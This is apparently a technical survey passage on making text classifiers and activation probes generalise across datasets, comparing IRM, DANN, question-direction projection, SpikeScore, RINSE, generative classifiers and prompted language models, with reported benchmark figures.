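$$\sum_d \Bigl[R_d(f) + \lambda\Bigl(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial w} R_d(w f)\Bigr)^2_{w=1}\Bigr]$$

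Here w multiplies all the classifier's raw scores. The penalty for a dataset is zero if making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not lower its loss on that dataset.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of one dataset and 70% of another of the same size. A classifier that uses only this shortcut ends up with 80% confidence, which is too low for the first dataset and too high for the second, so IRM adds a penalty for each. With λ = 100, the penalties total 3.8, about ten times the 0.39 by which the shortcut reduces the loss compared with guessing. Training therefore pushes the shortcut's weight almost to zero. If the shortcut agreed with the label 80% of the time in both datasets, the penalty would be zero and IRM would keep the shortcut.

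Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can't remove a shortcut that works equally well in every source, such as checking for a missing passage when all the negatives were made by deleting passages. It may also penalise a legitimate feature whose relationship to the label varies between sources. For example, Natural Questions and MuSiQue-Full label facts scattered over several paragraphs differently. Each source also needs both positive and negative examples, because in an all-positive dataset higher scores always lower the loss.

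Domain-adversarial training (DANN) tries to remove dataset identity from the classifier's internal features φ. A second classifier g tries to name the dataset from those features, while the features change to make it fail:

$$\min_{\phi,h}\,\max_g\;\sum_d R_d(h \circ \phi) - \lambda\,R_{\text{source}}(g \circ \phi)$$

Here h predicts the label from φ, and R_source is the cross-entropy of g. The two classifiers work against each other, so training can be unstable.

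DANN can also limit accuracy when datasets have different base rates. If the features have exactly the same distribution in two datasets, the classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both. If the base rates are 80% and 20%, its error rates on the two datasets sum to at least 60%, so its average accuracy can't exceed 70%. A class-conditional version avoids this problem by matching the features separately for each label, but it can't match a label that some source datasets don't have.

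### How much the alternative losses help

Most of the evidence about these losses comes from images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven collections of image datasets. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and the study left out one domain at a time for testing. It tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole process three times, which took 45,900 training runs.

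They also varied how they chose the settings, because earlier papers had often left this unclear. The table shows average accuracy on the left-out domains:

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM | DANN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
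| The test domain itself | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.4% |

No alternative method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four standard collections used for the comparison, so earlier papers had probably used weak baselines.

The average doesn't show IRM's one success, which was on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a planted shortcut. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% there and ordinary training reached 58.5%. With settings chosen on held-out training examples, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training reached 52.0%. IRM could remove the shortcut, but finding the right settings required labels from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have.

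Choosing settings by leaving out training domains gave worse results than choosing them on ordinary held-out examples. With ordinary training, however, Colored MNIST alone accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost, and the choice made little difference on the other six collections. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against using a second hold-out, inside the first, to choose settings.

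Later image studies have mostly found the same thing. *ERM++* (2023) further improved the tuning of ordinary training and outperformed all the recent methods on the same benchmark. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) still describes the alternatives as not consistently better under fair selection, and reports that combining several models helps much more. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), ordinary training averaged 78.6% on one collection, against 79.1% for IRM, 77.9% for Group DRO and 75.2% for DANN.

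IRM has done better on text when researchers controlled how the shortcut varied. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the output of an unchanged DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. Their models are therefore closer to probes than to fine-tuned cross-encoders. In one test, they inserted a word into book reviews as a shortcut. The word matched the label in 70% of one training set, 90% of another and none of the test set. Ordinary training scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. Across nine such tests, IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points over ordinary training where the shortcut was reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points where it still worked.

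Those gains depend on knowing roughly which shortcut to vary. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which IRM helped little when the training groups were the natural genres of MultiNLI, but helped more when researchers built groups in which a known bias varied. Question sets are natural groups too, so the right cue may not vary across them.

Choosing the strength of the penalty, λ, is also difficult. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews as a shortcut for predicting the reviewer's opinion. With λ = 10, accuracy on the test reviews rose from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, the classifier relied much less on the names, but accuracy fell to 70.4%.

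### Seven repairs that didn't close the gap

Fomin tried seven repairs on probes for malicious prompts, whose AUROC had fallen by 8.4 points under leave-one-dataset-out for Llama. Six used Llama and the last used Gemma, where the gap was 8.0 points:

| Repair | Change when a dataset is left out |
|---|---|
| Weight examples by 1/dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
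| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| DANN | +0.4 |
| Remove 16 directions that predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be measured in accuracy and the gap in AUROC, so they are only roughly comparable, but no repair came close to restoring the cross-validation score. Class balancing was unlikely to help, since most of the datasets had only one label. DANN's average change was small, but some datasets changed a lot, including one that gained 13 points and another that lost 9. Fomin found no setting that both improved the average and was stable between runs, but didn't search exhaustively.

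Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset an example came from, found the 16 directions in the activations that it relied on most, and deleted them before training the probe. The probe's average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, though it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Deleting 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points, so having fewer dimensions doesn't by itself explain the drop. The original probe had 9.2% of its weight norm in the deleted directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance.

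Fomin interprets this as partial overlap between the dataset and task signals, but not as proof that the two are causally entangled. The result shows that the deleted directions contained something that helped on unfamiliar datasets, so a developer can't assume everything that predicts the dataset is harmful.

The result doesn't show that the language model itself mixes the two signals. Because so many of the datasets have only one label, any direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts also helps identify the dataset, even if it detects malice perfectly. Repeating the test on sources that all contain both labels at the same rate would largely remove this ambiguity. The result also covers only linear directions in one layer of one language model, so a different method of removal might do less damage.

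### Changing what the classifier receives

Some of the larger reported gains come from changing the input. In *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), Yao, Feng and Xia propose question-answer orthogonal decomposition for detecting hallucinated answers. They take a language model's activations at the end of the question, h_Q, and at the end of its answer, h_A, and remove the part of h_A that points along h_Q:

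$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\,h_Q$$

If h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (4, 3), removing the part of h_A that lies along h_Q leaves (0, 3). The idea is that the question's direction contains much of the topic and style that differ between datasets. Yao and colleagues then select the layers and neurons that best separate correct from hallucinated answers in training, and train a small neural network on them.

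They trained on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. SAPLMA, an older probe that uses only the answer's activations, was the strongest answer-side baseline. The scores are AUROC × 100:

| Language model | SAPLMA | Question direction removed | The same, with h_Q added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 75.6 | 65.3 |
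| Qwen3-14B | 55.3 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.6 | 77.5 | 74.3 |

Removing the question's direction gained 13 to 21 points over SAPLMA. It also came within about 2 points of the same method trained on BioASQ, whereas SAPLMA lost 17 to 26 points. Adding the question's activations gave the best scores within each dataset but worse scores on the new dataset.

The projection explains only part of the improvement. On Qwen3-14B, a probe on the answer alone scored 66.1 when it used the same selection of layers and neurons, so the gain over this matched baseline was 10.6 points. On the larger Qwen model, the gain was 5.2 points. A probe that received only the question scored 71.1 and 73.0 on the two models, better than SAPLMA, so much of the transferable signal may be how hard the question is. The main results also come from a single random seed.

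The method adds only about 2% to the time needed to generate an answer, but it requires access to the language model's activations and separate vectors for the question and answer. A cross-encoder combines the question and answer from the first layer, so it has no equally simple projection.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, keep SAPLMA but change how they use its scores. After the language model answers, they prompt it with follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 turns, and score every turn. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in that sequence:

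$$\max_k \bigl| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \bigr|$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gives 0. Deng and colleagues expected more abrupt changes after a hallucinated answer, because the model is more likely to contradict itself when questioned. If a new dataset shifts all the probe's scores by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the formula, which may help with transfer.

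Deng and colleagues trained on one of six datasets at a time and tested on the other five. SpikeScore's average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 across four language models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for SAPLMA alone. Its advantage over another probe designed for transfer was much smaller, from 0.001 to 0.044. They describe their evaluation both as a mean over the test datasets and as a test on an equal mixture of them, and these two methods can give different AUROCs.

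Part of the gain doesn't need a trained probe, since scoring each turn by perplexity gave 0.67 to 0.72. SpikeScore's main drawback is that it needs 19 extra replies for every answer checked. It also works only on an existing answer, so it can't prevent a system from generating one when the evidence is insufficient.

RINSE avoids that by scoring only the question and the passages. Chen and colleagues combine three signals, one for each way they found that evidence can fall short:

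- Content coverage checks whether some passage matches each short stretch of the question.
- Answer span checks whether any passage contains a phrase that a trained model prefers to "no answer".
- Cross-passage evidence uses the activations of a small language model that receives the five most relevant passages together.

The first two use the best match in any passage, so they tend to rise as passages are added, even irrelevant ones. RINSE therefore subtracts the value c_r that is typical for a set E of that size, then puts the signals on a common scale and adds them:

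$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r=1}^{3} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here h_r is the raw signal for question q, and μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected signal in the training data. The weights are equal because the best signal differs between datasets.

The training examples had at most 22 passages each, while some examples in NeoQA have 120. To extend the correction, Chen and colleagues added up to 100 passages from other questions to their training examples, which made the examples larger without changing their labels. Together with a change to the third signal, this raised the NeoQA score from 0.673 to 0.773.

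RINSE's average paired accuracy over six datasets was 0.837, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method and 0.784 for a prompted frontier model. Chen and colleagues fitted the coverage weights, the cross-passage direction and the scaling without using the dataset being tested, but they used one answer-span model, trained on Natural Questions, for all six. Leaving out any signal lowered the average to between 0.779 and 0.817. However, content coverage alone did better than the combination on NeoQA, scoring 0.799, and RINSE scored only 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0.

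RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU. As a filter in front of 12 language models, it reduced how often they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. Its good average ranking therefore led to only a modest improvement in decisions.

### Modelling the text instead of the label

A generative classifier learns what texts with each label look like, then chooses the label under which a new text is most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this for text by putting a label token y in front of each example and training a language model to predict the words that follow:

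$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

Generative classifiers learn to predict the words of a text given its label. To classify a new text, they run it through the model once with each label and choose the label that makes the text most likely. An ordinary classifier has little left to learn once a shortcut predicts most labels, but a generative classifier is trained to predict every word, so it has to keep learning other features.

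Their generative classifiers had the best accuracy on unfamiliar or minority groups in all five benchmarks. On CivilComments, the only benchmark that contains text, accuracy on the worst group was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training and 58.1% for the best alternative. But accuracy on data like the training set fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. All the models started from random weights, so the comparison may not hold for a pre-trained cross-encoder.

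There is also a theoretical limit. In a mixed pool, the probability of a text given its label is

$$P(x \mid y) = \sum_d P(d \mid y)\,P(x \mid d, y)$$

If one dataset supplies most of the positive examples, P(d | y) reflects that imbalance, so a perfect generative classifier would use dataset identity just as a perfect ordinary classifier would. Generative classifiers may avoid shortcuts that come from the training process, but they still need balanced data.

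### Prompting instead of training

A prompted language model isn't trained on the dataset's labels, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested how often prompting is enough without fine-tuning. They replaced the predictors in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. They kept the papers' test sets and metrics, and wrote the prompts from the papers' definitions.

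Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all eight where the original method hadn't been trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. It did so on five of the six tasks with two possible labels, which is encouraging for yes-or-no judgements such as sufficiency. It fell short on the other 34 test sets, most often (in 18 cases) because of a labelling convention that wasn't clear from the label's name.

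Šuppa and Kopčan then allowed 500 training labels plus a validation set in 13 cases where Jev had fallen short. "Gap closed" is the median share of the difference between the plain prompt and the paper's method:

| Approach | Cost to build | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust Jev's probabilities | $0.04 | 23% |
| Search for better questions to ask Jev | $1.66 | 72% |
| Fine-tune an encoder, usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% |
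| Train an adapter for Qwen3.8-27B | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% |

Running Jev cost a median of $0.05 per 1,000 test items. Its price depends on input length, so judging sets of 20 paragraphs could cost much more.

These results measure accuracy on each paper's own data, where a fine-tuned model can use the dataset's shortcuts and conventions, so they may overstate its advantage on data from a new source. When Luo and colleagues tested sufficiency judges on other datasets, the plain prompt was slightly more accurate on average than the trained adapters. On MuSiQue, ChainCheck's untrained judge also separated broken chains from harmless edits better than the trained systems did, though not consistently elsewhere.

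Prompting has its own weakness, since small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. When Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts for detecting malicious instructions hidden in other text, detection rates ranged from 11% to 93%. The highest rate came from a prompt to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Commercial models can also change without notice, and identical requests can produce different answers. When Šuppa and Kopčan repeated 6,324 requests to Jev, 173 labels changed.

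Model size also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights had a paired accuracy of 0.540, compared with 0.784 for the frontier model using the same published prompt for judging sufficiency. A simpler yes-or-no prompt raised the small model's score to 0.664.

A prompted language model is a sensible baseline for any trained classifier because it is easy to try. The prompt should state the labelling rule, for example whether facts scattered over several passages count as sufficient, and the developer should fix its wording before testing. The developer can then test both systems on the same held-out datasets. If the trained classifier does better only on the sources it was trained on, fine-tuning is worthwhile for a system that will keep handling data from those sources, but the prompt is the better choice for a new source.
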